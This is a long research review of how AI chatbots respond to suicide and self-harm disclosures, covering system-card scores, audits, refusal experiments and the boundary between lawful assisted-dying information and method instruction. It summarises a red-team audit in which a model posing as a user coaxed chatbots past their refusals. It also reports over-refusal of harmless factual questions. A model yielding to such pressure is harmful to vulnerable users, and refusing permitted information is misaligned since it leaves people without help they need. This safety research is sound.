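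OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compared the August and October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model on a difficult test. Another language model graded the replies, and the score was the proportion that did not break OpenAI's rules. The score rose from 0.805 to 0.890 on cases about instructions for self-harm, and from 0.874 to 0.933 on cases in which the user expressed an intention to self-harm. The October version therefore still broke the rules in 11% of its replies to cases about instructions, down from 19.5% for the August version.

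In August 2026, OpenAI published results for several later models. On its standard self-harm test, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.846 and GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.844. Updates to GPT-5.5 Instant raised its score to 0.875 in May and 0.937 in June, cutting the proportion of unacceptable replies by more than half. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.934. OpenAI changes its policies, graders and test cases over time and warns against comparing scores from different system cards, so the drop from 0.890 in 2025 to 0.846 in 2026 doesn't show that the models became less safe.

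OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests closer to the hardest real cases. Usually no single message in these conversations reveals that the user may intend self-harm or violence, but the whole exchange can make the intention clear. The model has to detect the change and try to reduce the danger. OpenAI also ran the tests with a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations. OpenAI reported significant gains on every set of tests. GPT-6 Astra also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of how it treats teenagers, including on self-harm, although it improved most in other areas, such as eating disorders.

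According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra handled harmful requests more safely and also refused fewer harmless ones, which is evidence that it did not become safer simply by refusing more often. OpenAI also claims that Astra better resists deliberate attempts to defeat its safeguards. However, the fixed set of attacks in the system card covers biological, violent and cybersecurity risks, so the result on that set is only indirect evidence about suicide.

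Newer models are not always better at discussing suicide. Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were worse in some ways than earlier models. Anthropic addressed this largely by updating the system prompt on claude.ai, so the problem may remain in other companies' apps that use the models through an API.

### Why hard-case scores are not failure rates

OpenAI built its test around difficult cases, including ones in which its existing models did not yet give ideal replies. It also tests the model without ChatGPT's additional safeguards, some of which would block a bad reply before the user saw it. A score of 0.93 therefore does not mean that ChatGPT gives a harmful reply in 7% of conversations about self-harm.

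As an invented example, suppose people have a million conversations about self-harm with a chatbot, and 10,000 of these are as hard as the test cases. If the model fails in 7% of the hard conversations and 0.01% of the others, it will fail about 800 times. The overall failure rate is 0.08%, although the score on the hard cases is 0.93.

Choosing cases that an earlier model got wrong can also exaggerate progress. If two equally good models each fail on a random 5% of cases, and a tester keeps only the cases the first model failed, the first will score zero and the second about 95%. OpenAI changed its models between tests, so its gains may well be real, but part of the measured improvement could come from how the cases were chosen.

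Anthropic also tests newer Claude models on hard cases by having them continue, from the middle, real conversations about mental health, suicide or self-harm that users shared as feedback. Many of these conversations were with older models, which sometimes handled them badly. The test measures whether a newer model recovers after a poor start, but not how often it would make one itself.

Even a low failure rate could affect many people. If one in 1,000 of the roughly 1.2 million people a week in OpenAI's 2025 estimate received method information, that would be 1,200 people a week. OpenAI says it continues to monitor these categories after it releases a model. Its test scores would be much easier to interpret if it also published the failure rate in a random sample of real conversations about suicide, with an estimate of how many harmful replies its reviewers or classifiers miss.

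### The Canadian audit

While RAND asked its questions directly, *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) examined what a determined user could get from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI. The tests took place in May and June 2026 and covered six kinds of harm named in a Canadian online-safety bill, including inducing a child to self-harm.

One language model acted as the user and repeatedly requested harmful content over several messages, in English or French. Another rated how specific and convincing each reply was, and counted an attempt as successful only if the chatbot fully or almost fully complied. Of 420 attempts, 145 (35%) succeeded. That figure covers all six harms, so it is not a rate for suicide or self-harm. Other researchers have also found in tests that reframing a request can get past a chatbot's refusal.

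The differences between products were much larger than any difference between languages. Attempts succeeded 62% of the time against Gemini's API and 67% against its app, compared with 62% against ChatGPT's API and 38% against its app. The rate was 5% for Meta AI's app, where a classifier blocked many conversations before the model could reply, and 2% for the API of Anthropic's Claude Haiku.

Steel and colleagues describe a fortyfold gap between products, apparently comparing Gemini's app with Claude Haiku's API, where one of 60 attempts succeeded. A second success would have cut the ratio to twenty. The consumer apps for Gemini and Meta AI differ by a factor of about thirteen, which is still large enough to show that developers can provide much better protection than some do.

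The self-harm results rest on very few attempts. Gemini's app produced dangerous detail in two of six attempts at one request, and ChatGPT's API produced harmful content in two of six attempts at another, which was about eating, not suicide. Claude refused every version, and Meta AI blocked the exchange. Two harmful responses in six attempts show that the failure happens, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 78%.

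Steel and colleagues also found that ChatGPT's app mostly used a smaller model than the one they had tested through the API, and sometimes a more powerful one. They therefore could not tell whether the app was safer because of its safeguards or because of the different models. If OpenAI was already using different models in the app in March, that might help explain why the app did worse than the API on RAND's most dangerous questions.

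Claude had the highest overall rate of direct responses in RAND's test, but its API was the most resistant system in the Canadian study. The studies tested different Claude models and measured different things. RAND counted a short factual answer to a question about suicide as a direct response, but such an answer could fall well short of the detailed compliance that the Canadian researchers required. A model can resist sustained pressure to write something clearly harmful and still answer a simple question that it should have declined. Someone choosing a chatbot for a school or clinic would need results from both kinds of test.

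Anyone using these results would also need to know how recent they are. Steel and colleagues tested a newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, through its API, and attempts succeeded 77% of the time in English and 47% in French. The overall failure rate was about the same as the older model's, but they found that the update had made some kinds of harm more likely and others less likely. A product that passed a self-harm test could therefore fail it after an update, even if its overall safety score had not changed.

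## When refusing does harm

A woman tells a chatbot that she wants to die, and it replies that it can't discuss this. A student asks how many people died by suicide last year and gets only a helpline number. A man describes months of despair, and the chatbot answers kindly and at length without detecting that he may be in danger.

The woman and the student were both refused, but the refusal could leave the woman alone at a dangerous moment, while the student mostly loses time. The man's chatbot didn't refuse, so a developer who only counts refusals would miss his case. The most detailed experiment so far suggests that making models more willing to engage can produce more replies like the one he got.

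### Harmless questions

Over-refusal is easiest to see with factual questions. Zuromski and colleagues cite tests in which many chatbots refused to answer questions as basic as what suicide is. The large companies have mostly fixed this, and the apps in RAND's 2026 audit answered 99% of the questions that clinicians rated very low risk.

A chatbot built for mental health can be much more restrictive than a general-purpose one. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) gave RAND's 30 questions to Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, and to three GPT-5 models. The GPT-5 models always answered the very-low-risk questions, most of which ask for statistics, while Ash answered them directly only 5% of the time. Ash also almost never directly answered the high- and very-high-risk questions, which is what most clinicians would want. But it answered low-risk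 questions about five times as often as very-low-risk ones, so its caution didn't follow the clinicians' ratings at the safe end of the scale.

Refusing to answer probably does little harm to most of Ash's users, who come for support and can look up a suicide rate elsewhere. A refusal would matter more to a father who asks which warning signs to look for in his daughter, because what he does next may depend on the answer.

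### An experiment with eight models

Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, tested how eight language models reply to people who disclose suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They gave the models 1,504 real posts from a Reddit peer-support community for people with suicidal thoughts, 1,500 from a social media dataset for detecting self-harm, and 243 from X that annotators had labelled as self-harm.

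Each model answered the posts under four different prompts. The first asked only for a kind, clear and helpful reply. The second added labels describing the post. For the Reddit posts, the labels came from a classifier and covered themes such as loneliness, feeling like a burden, or possible very high suicide risk. For the other posts, they indicated that annotators had found self-harm. The third prompt replaced the labels with a protocol for responding that the researchers developed with clinicians. The fourth included both.

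The protocol has three levels. In a crisis, the model should reply in about 150 words, saying plainly that it is worried about the person's safety, acknowledging their distress, and pointing them to emergency services and the 988 crisis line. It should also ask whether they are safe now and encourage them to contact someone who can be with them. At the middle level, the model asks directly about suicidal thoughts and may suggest a brief coping step. At the lowest level, it helps with the person's request and doesn't mention suicide unless the post calls for it.

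Two AI judges, both using the model GPT-5-nano, scored the replies without being shown which model or prompt had produced them. One judge counted refusals, including replies that only sent the person elsewhere or offered sympathy that would fit almost any post. The other flagged any reply with at least one of 29 faults, such as missing signs of danger, giving wrong information about a support service, agreeing with a harmful belief, or sounding too certain.

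The table gives the results for the Reddit posts.

| Model | Refused, plain prompt | Flagged, plain prompt | Flagged, labels | Flagged, protocol | Flagged, both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.3% | 39.4% | 56.7% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 0.7% | 63.9% | 62.6% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 21.5% | 49.3% | 59.4% | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.4% | 48.8% | 49.9% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
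| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 55.5% | 71.8% | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.9% | 51.7% | 64.4% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 26.5% | 26.7% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 0.4% | 17.8% | 18.6% | 2.2% | 1.9% |

With the plain prompt, models that rarely refused did not always reply well. MedGemma refused less than 1% of the time, but the judge flagged more of its replies than any other model's. Phi-4-mini refused about 30 times as often and had fewer flagged replies. For most models, the most common fault was paying too little attention to what the person had disclosed.

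Adding the labels reduced refusals in the models that refused most. Llama's refusal rate fell from 12.9% to 1.2%. Phi-4-mini's outright refusals fell from 9.2% to 1.9%, but an increase in generic sympathy and bare referrals offset more than half of that drop. The share of flagged replies, however, rose significantly in four of the eight models and fell significantly in none.

The labels had mixed effects on the other two sets of posts. MedGemma improved on both, but the share of Gemma's replies to the X posts that were flagged rose from 24.3% to 67.4%. This was largely because Gemma gave more inaccurate information, such as recommending support services that were irrelevant or not credible.

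The wording of the prompt may explain part of the increase. It told the models not to mention the labels explicitly, so a model may avoid naming suicide at all, which the judge could count as inattention. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that recognising risk makes a model's replies worse, but it gives developers a reason not to assume that a chatbot will reply better if it is given a classifier's result without instructions for using it.

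The protocol worked much better. Used alone, it significantly reduced flagged replies in 22 of 24 comparisons, each testing one model on one set of posts. Both exceptions were on the small X set. With the labels added, it reduced them significantly in all 24, leaving 1.9% to 3.3% of replies flagged on the Reddit posts, 2.7% to 6.1% on the self-harm dataset and 2.1% to 6.6% on the X posts. It also reduced refusals in the models that had refused most.

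These gains are large, but the scoring favours the protocol. The protocol requires models to respond to signs of danger and refer people to human help, and the judge counts failing to do either as a fault. A 150-word reply that gives no general advice also has fewer chances to be wrong. The judge is itself a language model, and chatbots tend to overrate replies that sound warm. Each model also received only one post at a time, with no conversation before or after it.

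Even so, a company that builds an app on someone else's model could easily add a similar protocol to its system prompt. The experiment is a good reason to try this, but not evidence that it would make users safer. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can't show whether people would find a reply supportive, seek help because of it, or do better afterwards.

### Why a model may decline a disclosure

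Goel and colleagues also examined the internal activity of six of the models to see why they refused. They compared the activity produced by harmful and harmless requests, leaving out requests about suicide and self-harm, and identified a pattern associated with refusal. They then checked whether the same pattern appeared when a model declined to engage with someone who had disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

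The pattern predicted refusals in Phi-4-mini and Llama, the two models that refused most. It was stronger for a disclosure the model had refused outright than for one it had answered in 73% to 93% of comparisons, depending on the model and the posts, where chance would give 50%. Most of the other models refused too rarely to test this properly, and on one set of posts the pattern predicted gpt-oss-20b's refusals no better than chance.

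At least some models may therefore refuse to engage with a disclosure through the same internal process they use to refuse help with a crime. That would explain why a person who has asked for nothing dangerous can get the same reply as someone who has. Goel and colleagues point out that a shared process doesn't prove that the model misclassifies the disclosure as a harmful request.

Reducing refusals does not necessarily make replies safer. In an experiment, the researchers reduced the influence of this pattern in Phi-4-mini and Llama, and outright refusals of disclosures almost disappeared. But the share of flagged replies rose in five of six comparisons. For Phi-4-mini on the Reddit posts, it rose from 44.7% to 71.4%, in a sample that deliberately included many posts the model had refused. Both models also became less likely to name the risk of suicide or self-harm.

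The protocol also weakened the pattern, which made the model more likely to reply, but it helped mainly by specifying what the model should say. When the researchers restored the pattern in Phi-4-mini and left the protocol in place, some refusals returned, but only 3.7% of replies to the Reddit posts had a fault.

### Losing the invitation to talk

Clinicians have found that a model can keep replying but stop encouraging the person to say more, which is a less obvious kind of withdrawal. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, a study by Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 43 clinicians and trainees played fictional clients who disclosed seven risk factors, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt, one by one. They rated 829 replies from OLMo-2-32b, an open model released in 2025.

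The model almost always expressed empathy and suggested finding support, but it invited the person to continue the discussion in only 14% of replies. By the seventh disclosure, it was about 16% as likely to do so as at the first. It became more likely to acknowledge the risk as the conversation went on, so the decline in invitations was not simply a failure to retain what the person had said.

A clinician normally wants to hear more as the danger becomes clearer. Judd and colleagues cite research showing that asking about suicide in clinical settings doesn't cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them. Their own study had only one person rate each reply, and it covers one model, so other models may behave differently.

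Developers can easily miss this fault if they test only for a kind tone or a helpline number. In the early 2024 tests by Van Meter and colleagues, Gemini gave a crisis number in 29 of 30 replies but was supportive in only six, while the free version of ChatGPT was supportive in 29 of 30 but never gave a number. Neither measure shows whether the person felt able to go on talking.

### Teaching a model to refuse better

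A request for method information still calls for a refusal, so some researchers have tried to improve how models word it. *PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) matches 8,019 prompts about suicide and self-harm, substance use, weapons, violence and sexual crimes to 14 handwritten replies reviewed by an expert in psychology. Each reply declines supportively, offers a short calming or self-help step, refers the person to outside help, and closes with a few kind words.

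The researchers tried two ways of getting the model Qwen 3.5 27B to reply like this. One was a long system prompt that explained the approach and gave examples. The other was fine-tuning, or further training, on the handwritten replies. An AI judge then scored 500 replies on whether the model refused, used a recognised psychological strategy, referred the person to outside help, and addressed what they had written.

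The system prompt raised the average score from 71.9 to 92.0 out of 100, and the proportion of replies with a referral rose from 64.8% to 95.2%. But on a separate test of 250 harmless prompts worded to look dangerous, the model refused 24.0% with the new system prompt, compared with 13.2% without a system prompt. Those prompts cover many subjects, so the increase doesn't measure how often the model would refuse a harmless question about suicide.

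Fine-tuning made the model refuse all 500 prompts and almost always give a referral, but its replies fitted the person's message less well. They often followed a generic crisis script. Some treated factual or harmless prompts as emergencies, gave the wrong kind of resource, or responded to a victim or witness as though that person were planning the violence. Fine-tuning used only 14 target replies, which gave the model little chance to learn how to adapt to each message.

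The fine-tuned model refused only 3.6% of the 250 harmless prompts, but it also refused only 17% of a matching set of unsafe prompts, compared with 59% for the original model. It had probably learned to apply a script to familiar kinds of prompt rather than to judge whether a request was dangerous.

Barmina and colleagues compared their AI judge's ratings with those of two people on 50 replies and found moderate to substantial agreement. As in Goel's experiment, the scoring rewards several of the things the system prompt asks for. The study supports the claim that developers can make refusals kinder and more informative, but the side effects it found are a reason to test every new version on harmless questions as well.

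### What 20,000 real conversations add

Stamatis and colleagues gave RAND's questions to Ash and also audited 20,000 of its real conversations, half from September 2025 and half from December. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI.

Ash has two layers of protection. The conversational model can offer crisis resources in its replies, and a separate classifier checks the user's messages and can display a banner. For the audit, an AI judge searched the conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury. When the judge found signs that the classifier had not flagged, two clinical psychologists read the conversation, and a third resolved any disagreement.

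The psychologists confirmed 80 conversations about suicide or self-injury that the classifier had missed. The conversational model had given crisis resources in 77 of them. The other three involved self-injury without suicidal thoughts, and made up 0.015% of all the conversations, or 0.38% of the 800 that the AI judge had flagged for possible risk.

The true number of misses could be higher, because nobody read the conversations that the AI judge screened out. In September, the psychologists reviewed any conversation that the judge had flagged in at least one of four passes, but in December a conversation needed three flags. This stricter threshold may partly explain why the December sample produced no failures.

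Stamatis and colleagues contrast these figures with the much higher failure rates they found in tests. On ten self-harm prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, Ash gave harmful content in 0.4% of first replies and 10% of second replies, compared with 29% and 23% for GPT-5.2. Part of the gap between tests and real use is expected, because the test prompts were deliberately dangerous and the researchers tested Ash's conversational model without its classifier, which real users also had.

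The audit also looked for a different failure than the tests did, missing crisis resources rather than harmful content. If Ash had displayed a banner and then said something harmful, the audit would have counted the conversation as a success. The audit's low rate is therefore not evidence that the tests exaggerate how often Ash gives harmful replies.

The audit supports using both a classifier and the conversational model, since the model caught nearly all the confirmed cases that the classifier missed. But one of the three failures gives reason to doubt how the audit counted them. The user later wrote that an urge to self-harm had passed after talking to Ash, but the audit counted the conversation as a failure because Ash hadn't given a crisis number.

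### How people experience refusals

For *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), Tang, Qian and colleagues surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. Thirteen of the users had experienced a refusal. One said that being told a subject was inappropriate made her feel ashamed. Another felt he was losing a friend. A third found it infantilising to be told to see a doctor after he mentioned that alcohol now made him more tired than when he was young. A professional warned that someone who already felt hopeless might conclude that even the AI didn't want to help.

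A gentler reply didn't always solve the problem. Tang and colleagues count it as a refusal when a model changes the subject, so their definition includes some safe completions. The woman who had felt ashamed came to prefer blunt refusals because she could at least tell what was happening. She found the softer ones distancing because they sounded like the chatbot she relied on but contained stock phrases. She also said that advice to go for a walk or enjoy nature ignored her disability and could cause more distress. Users suggested that a chatbot ask what they meant before refusing, and explain its limits without implying that they had done something wrong.

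But a refusal can be distressing and still be right. The man who felt he was losing a friend later decided that ChatGPT had been right to send him for help, and wished he had listened sooner. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. On a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4, survey respondents rated the short-term effects of refusals at 3.49, or slightly harmful, and the long-term effects at 4.07, or roughly neutral.

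Tang and colleagues drew the scenarios in their survey from news reports and Reddit, where people are more likely to describe bad experiences than good ones. Many of the refusals users described were unrelated to suicide. The interviews help explain how a refusal can hurt, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

### People who turned to a chatbot in a crisis

For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues collected written accounts from 53 US adults who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis. About two-thirds had used ChatGPT. Roughly a third said they had no professional or friend available at the time, and a similar share feared people would judge them. One person's only support was the boyfriend they were having trouble with.

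Of these people, 79% were somewhat or extremely satisfied with the experience. Many reported doing something constructive afterwards, such as turning to another person for support. Their accounts matter when designing refusals, because for some of them the chatbot was the only help available at the time.

The survey responses are weaker evidence about suicide. Only four of the 53 respondents said they were having active suicidal thoughts when they turned to the chatbot. The survey could not include anyone who had died, and people who distrust chatbots would not have qualified. Chatbots also tend to agree with users, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to safety.

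### What happens after the helpline number

Many tests use a helpline number as a sign of a safe reply, but the number helps only if the person uses it. More than half of the people in Ajmani's survey had never tried a helpline, and only three said they would often or always be likely to contact one in a crisis. Zuromski and colleagues describe interviews and similar research with adults who used chatbots during crises. The chatbots had referred them to a crisis line, but none reported using one, and some found the referral itself distressing.

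Ajmani and colleagues cite evidence that helplines reduce immediate risk for the people who contact them, but that few people contact one after a search engine shows them the number.

Some people have specific reasons not to call a crisis line. One of Tang's participants worried that calling 988 could bring the police, and felt that an earlier check on her location had invaded her privacy. In the US, crisis lines can trace callers and send emergency services, including police, if staff believe the danger is imminent. A chatbot doesn't address that fear by repeating the number. Trained people can sometimes get more people to use services by asking what is stopping them and giving them information about it, but nobody has tested whether a chatbot can do this well.

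In a test of 29 chatbots that Zuromski and colleagues cite, most offered emergency resources but often gave inaccurate information about them. Some platforms now let users contact a crisis line from inside the chat, which avoids wrong numbers and removes a step. The companies that run these platforms can see how many people click, but they have not published figures for young users, and outside researchers cannot access them.

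None of these studies measured suicide attempts or deaths. A cold refusal may sometimes contribute to a death, and a better reply may sometimes prevent one, but nobody has measured how often either happens.

Contact with a helpline would be much easier to study than deaths. A developer could randomly assign users to see the crisis number alone or to see it with an offer of help preparing for the call, such as an honest explanation of when a helpline might involve the police. Neither group would receive method information. Crisis services could then count how many people in each group made contact, without telling the developer what anyone said.

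## Where information about lawful assisted dying ends and method instruction begins

A chatbot can explain the law and procedure of assisted dying, but it should withhold anything that would help a person bring about the same death alone. Most questions clearly fall into one category or the other. The difficult ones come from people whom the law excludes. Some laws also make it risky to discuss even the lawful process.

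### What makes assisted dying regulated

Assisted dying is now lawful in every Australian state, under laws that differ in detail but share a structure. *Voluntary assisted dying* (Townend and Burns, 2026) describes that structure for family doctors. The patient must be an adult resident with an advanced, progressive illness that will cause death, and must find the suffering intolerable. They must have mental capacity at every stage, including the moment of death, and must make the request themselves, three times.

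Two specially trained doctors assess the patient independently and must consult a specialist if they are unsure. A board in each state checks that every application complies with the law. A central pharmacy service controls the medication. Patients who will take it themselves appoint a contact person, who must by law return it if the patient dies without using it. The process usually takes two to six weeks, and the patient can stop at any point. States also publish figures on assisted deaths. Victoria recorded 371 in 2023–24, or 0.84% of all deaths there.

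These controls work only in combination, because a careful capacity assessment protects nobody who can get the means without one, and controlling the supply does little if the assessors approve everyone. Someone who has learned only the method has none of this protection, because nobody has confirmed their diagnosis, asked whether a relative is pressuring them, looked for depression or offered better pain relief.

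### How the rules differ in late 2026

| Place | Is it lawful? | How close to death the person must be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queensland | Yes | Within 12 months |
| Victoria | Yes | Within six months, or 12 for neurodegenerative illness; 12 for everyone from April 2027 |
| Australian Capital Territory | Yes, since November 2025 | Approaching the end of life, with no fixed period |
| Canada | Yes | No fixed period |
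| England and Wales | No | Not applicable |

A woman with cancer who has about nine months to live could qualify for assisted dying in Queensland but not yet in Victoria. Australia's Northern Territory has passed an assisted dying law that takes effect in 2028.

On 27 October 2026, Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, introduced Bill C-41, which would bar assisted dying for mental illness alone and allow people to request it in advance (Canadian Press, *Canada Bill Would Ban MAID for Mental Illness, Allow Advance Requests*, 2026). Canada already excludes mental illness alone, but only temporarily. *Breaking down Bill C-41* (MAiD in Canada, Magennis and Carlson, 2026) explains that the bill would remove the exclusion's expiry date and allow advance requests only where a province or territory permits them.

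In September 2026 the House of Commons rejected a bill to allow assisted dying in England and Wales by 286 votes to 270. The bill would have covered adults with less than six months to live, subject to approval by two doctors and an expert panel (Pylas, 2026, *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying*). One MP, the cancer surgeon Zubir Ahmed, told the Commons that he is wrong as often as he is right when judging whether a patient has six months left.

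The Commons had passed an almost identical bill the year before. A chatbot that relied on older training data might therefore tell a dying man in Leeds that the law was about to change. A good answer requires his location and a check of the current law, and it should state how recent the information is.

### What people in England can be told

The Suicide Act 1961 makes it a crime in England and Wales to do something capable of encouraging or assisting suicide, with the intention of encouraging or assisting it. The maximum sentence is 14 years. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Policy for Prosecutors in Respect of Cases of Encouraging or Assisting Suicide* (2010), a person can commit the offence without knowing the other person, and even if nobody attempts suicide. The offence applies online as it does elsewhere. But someone who only explains the law does not commit it.

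Even with enough evidence, prosecutors must decide whether a prosecution is in the public interest. They are more likely to prosecute a stranger who gave "specific information" through a website or publication, and less likely to prosecute someone who acted wholly from compassion or tried to dissuade the person. English law already distinguishes between explaining the rules and helping with the act, but the distinction depends on someone's intention as well as what they say.

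The British Medical Association's *Responding to patient requests for assisted dying* (2025) gives doctors more practical advice. It says the only thing they should explain about assisted dying is that encouraging or assisting suicide is a crime. They should not advise on methods, suggest going abroad or put the patient in touch with organisations that promote assisted dying. But they should listen, explore the reasons for the request, and explain the lawful options, including pain relief and having no treatment. If the patient still wants to die, the doctor must not abandon them.

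The BMA quotes Lord Sumption, a Supreme Court judge, who wrote in 2014 that doctors may not advise patients on how to end their lives but need not keep them "in ignorance of the truth" about the care available. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors, had to consider the same boundary after claimants challenged its guidance in 2013. According to the GMC's *Revised guidance for doctors on giving advice to patients on assisted suicide*, the claimants argued that the guidance was disproportionate and did not make its consequences clear enough.

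The BMA's advice is mostly a good model for a chatbot, but it is stricter about other countries than a chatbot needs to be. A patient may give special weight to a doctor's suggestion that they go abroad. But a chatbot that says some countries allow assisted dying, in reply to a direct question, is giving a legal fact found in any encyclopedia. Helping someone plan the journey would be different, because in England that could amount to assisting a suicide.

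### A working line

These rules suggest that a chatbot can explain the law, eligibility criteria, steps, safeguards and palliative options, and how to reach an official service where assisted dying is lawful. It should withhold substances, amounts, equipment, techniques, comparisons between methods, and ways to get supplies outside the system. For anything in between, the developer can ask whether the answer would help someone acting alone.

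Lawful assisted dying procedures include method instructions, so a chatbot cannot exclude those instructions if it allows all information that belongs to a lawful procedure. In Victoria, a doctor must tell the patient how to take the medication before prescribing it. By then the patient has been through both assessments and can ask the doctor questions about the instructions. An approved patient loses very little if a public chatbot withholds the same instructions, because their own clinicians will provide them. If the chatbot gave them out, they would reach people whom nobody had assessed.

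A woman who has applied for assisted dying in Queensland might ask a chatbot what will happen on the day. The chatbot can tell her that she can choose who is with her, that the death can often take place at home, that she can change her mind, and that her family will have support afterwards. If she asks what the medication is or how it works, it should refer her to her doctor or the pharmacy service.

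If a patient asks a chatbot whether an assisted death will hurt, a yes or no would give her information about a method, and promising a peaceful death might also encourage someone who had not decided. The chatbot could ask what she is afraid of, explain how palliative care teams treat pain, and suggest that she ask her doctors whether it will hurt. This doesn't fully answer her question, but her doctors can tell her the rest.

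An official guide for patients may contain method instructions as well as information about lawful assisted dying. A chatbot that searches the web and summarises such a guide could repeat the instructions even if the user didn't ask for them. The developer therefore has to check the chatbot's answers, even when the source is a government health department.

### Hard cases

If a terminally ill man in England asks a chatbot how he can get an assisted death, it can tell him that it is illegal there, that Parliament has just rejected a change in the law, and that he has a right to refuse treatment. It can also help him prepare questions for a palliative care team and record his wishes in case he loses capacity. If he asks for a method because the law has left him no alternative, it should still decline. He may well be competent and certain of his decision, and he will have fewer choices than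 a man with the same illness in Queensland. That is a serious drawback, and people who believe in a right to die will think it too great. But the chatbot cannot verify that he is ill, and the method would be just as dangerous to a healthy person who told it the same story.

Someone assessors have turned down may need more help than someone who has just begun to ask. Townend and Burns list several reasons people are found ineligible, including not having a life-limiting illness, lacking capacity and not yet being close enough to death. A person in the last group may qualify later, so the chatbot can explain the time limits and suggest asking the assessing doctor what would have to change. Whatever the reason, the refusal may have taken away something the person was relying on, and the chatbot should ask directly whether they are thinking of suicide. Giving them a method would bypass the assessment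 that found them ineligible.

Carers can ask about the assisted dying process but cannot request it on the patient's behalf. Australian states run navigator services for patients, families and the public, and a chatbot can give their contact details. It can also explain that unused medication must be returned, and refer questions about storage to the pharmacist. If a husband asks how he could help his wife die outside the legal process, the chatbot can't tell whether she wants to die or he wants her to. It should withhold the method, explain that he could face prosecution, and ask how they are both coping, because he may be exhausted or she may be in treatable pain.

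Clinicians usually have a better source of instructions than a public chatbot. In Australia, doctors who provide assisted dying complete mandatory training and work with the state pharmacy service, so they can ask colleagues who know who they are. A chatbot can still help them with the law, which is easy to get wrong. In South Australia, and in Victoria until April 2027, a doctor may discuss assisted dying only after the patient has raised it. In most other states, a doctor can bring it up as part of a wider conversation about end-of-life care.

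A novelist may find the assessments more useful than the medical details. A chapter could follow a retired teacher who has to repeat her request to a doctor she barely knows while her son waits in the car, hoping she will be turned down. A chatbot can write this chapter accurately without including the method, as in the safe completion described earlier.

The hardest user to answer may be one who is depressed and has learned the vocabulary of assisted dying. Suppose a 28-year-old with no physical illness writes that his suffering is intolerable and that he has capacity, and asks whether he is eligible. The legal answer depends on where he lives. In Australia he is not eligible, because he has no illness that will cause his death. Canada also excludes him for now, and Bill C-41 would keep that exclusion. A few countries, including the Netherlands and Belgium, allow assisted death for psychiatric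 suffering after a long assessment.

Wherever he lives, the chatbot would be making a mistake if it gave only the legal answer. If it tells him he doesn't qualify and stops, he may take it as another rejection. It should treat his message as a possible disclosure of suicidal thoughts, ask whether he is thinking of ending his life and whether he is safe tonight, and explain the law briefly and honestly. It should not tell him that his reasons are sound, because that would encourage him to end his life.

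But a chatbot that asked the young man how he was feeling, and didn't ask the woman with cancer, would make the distinction that disability groups object to. The BMA tells doctors that any patient's wish to die can be a sign of depression, fear or a practical problem that someone could solve, so the chatbot should ask her too. Unlike him, she may also want to know about the next assessment, and a chatbot that treated her inquiry purely as an emergency would fail her.

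### How Australian law blurs the line

In 2005, when assisted dying was illegal throughout Australia, the federal parliament made it an offence to use a "carriage service" for certain material about suicide. A carriage service is almost any electronic communication, including a phone call, an email or a video consultation. One offence covers material that counsels or incites suicide, and another covers material that promotes a particular method or gives instruction on one. Both require the person to intend that someone use the material in that way. Taking part in public debate about euthanasia is not enough to commit either offence. Parliament was mainly concerned with pro-suicide websites and online instructions.

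The states then legalised assisted dying, but nobody amended the federal offences. Nicholas Carr, a Melbourne doctor, asked the Federal Court of Australia to declare that a death under Victoria's law was not "suicide" under those offences. In *Carr v Attorney-General (Cth)* (2023), Justice Abraham ruled against him. The federal law did not define suicide, so the word had its ordinary meaning of intentionally taking one's own life, whether or not a state had authorised it. A doctor who gave a patient the required instructions by phone would therefore break federal law, but could lawfully give them in person. The constitution gives federal law priority, so Victoria's law has no effect where the two conflict.

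Carr had argued that parliament wanted to protect vulnerable people from pressure, and that lawful assisted dying did not harm them in this way. The judge accepted that protecting vulnerable people was one of parliament's aims. But she found that parliament had also wanted to stop people from sending instructions, and had known that the offences could cover doctors talking to patients.

The ruling leaves some uncertainty about conversations that do not mention a method. Justice Abraham found that Victoria's law conflicts with federal law where it authorises doctors to give information about particular methods electronically. She also cited official advice from 2005 that the federal offences would not cover counselling about suicide, such as that provided by the crisis line Lifeline, unless it encouraged the act or gave advice on carrying it out. On that reading, a doctor who only explains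 the eligibility rules by phone seems to run little risk. A full assessment by video is riskier because it is a step towards a death that federal law treats as suicide.

*Voluntary Assisted Dying and the Legality of Using a Telephone*, by Del Villar, Close and colleagues, reached a similar view before the ruling. It found real legal risk, especially for acts that directly facilitate the death. It also argued that the offences do not apply when a practitioner gives the medication, because the patient has not performed the act that causes death, but the court's declaration does not include this exception.

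Health services became cautious before they knew exactly where the legal line was. A week after the judgment, SWSPHN (2023), a primary care network in south-western Sydney, told providers not to use telehealth "for any matters, or even conversations" about assisted dying. The National Secular Lobby's *Why can't a doctor discuss assisted dying over the phone?* (2026) puts the fine at about A$364,000 for each offence, so caution is understandable. But like over-refusal by a chatbot, it keeps people from getting information they need about a lawful process because that information is close to what the law forbids.

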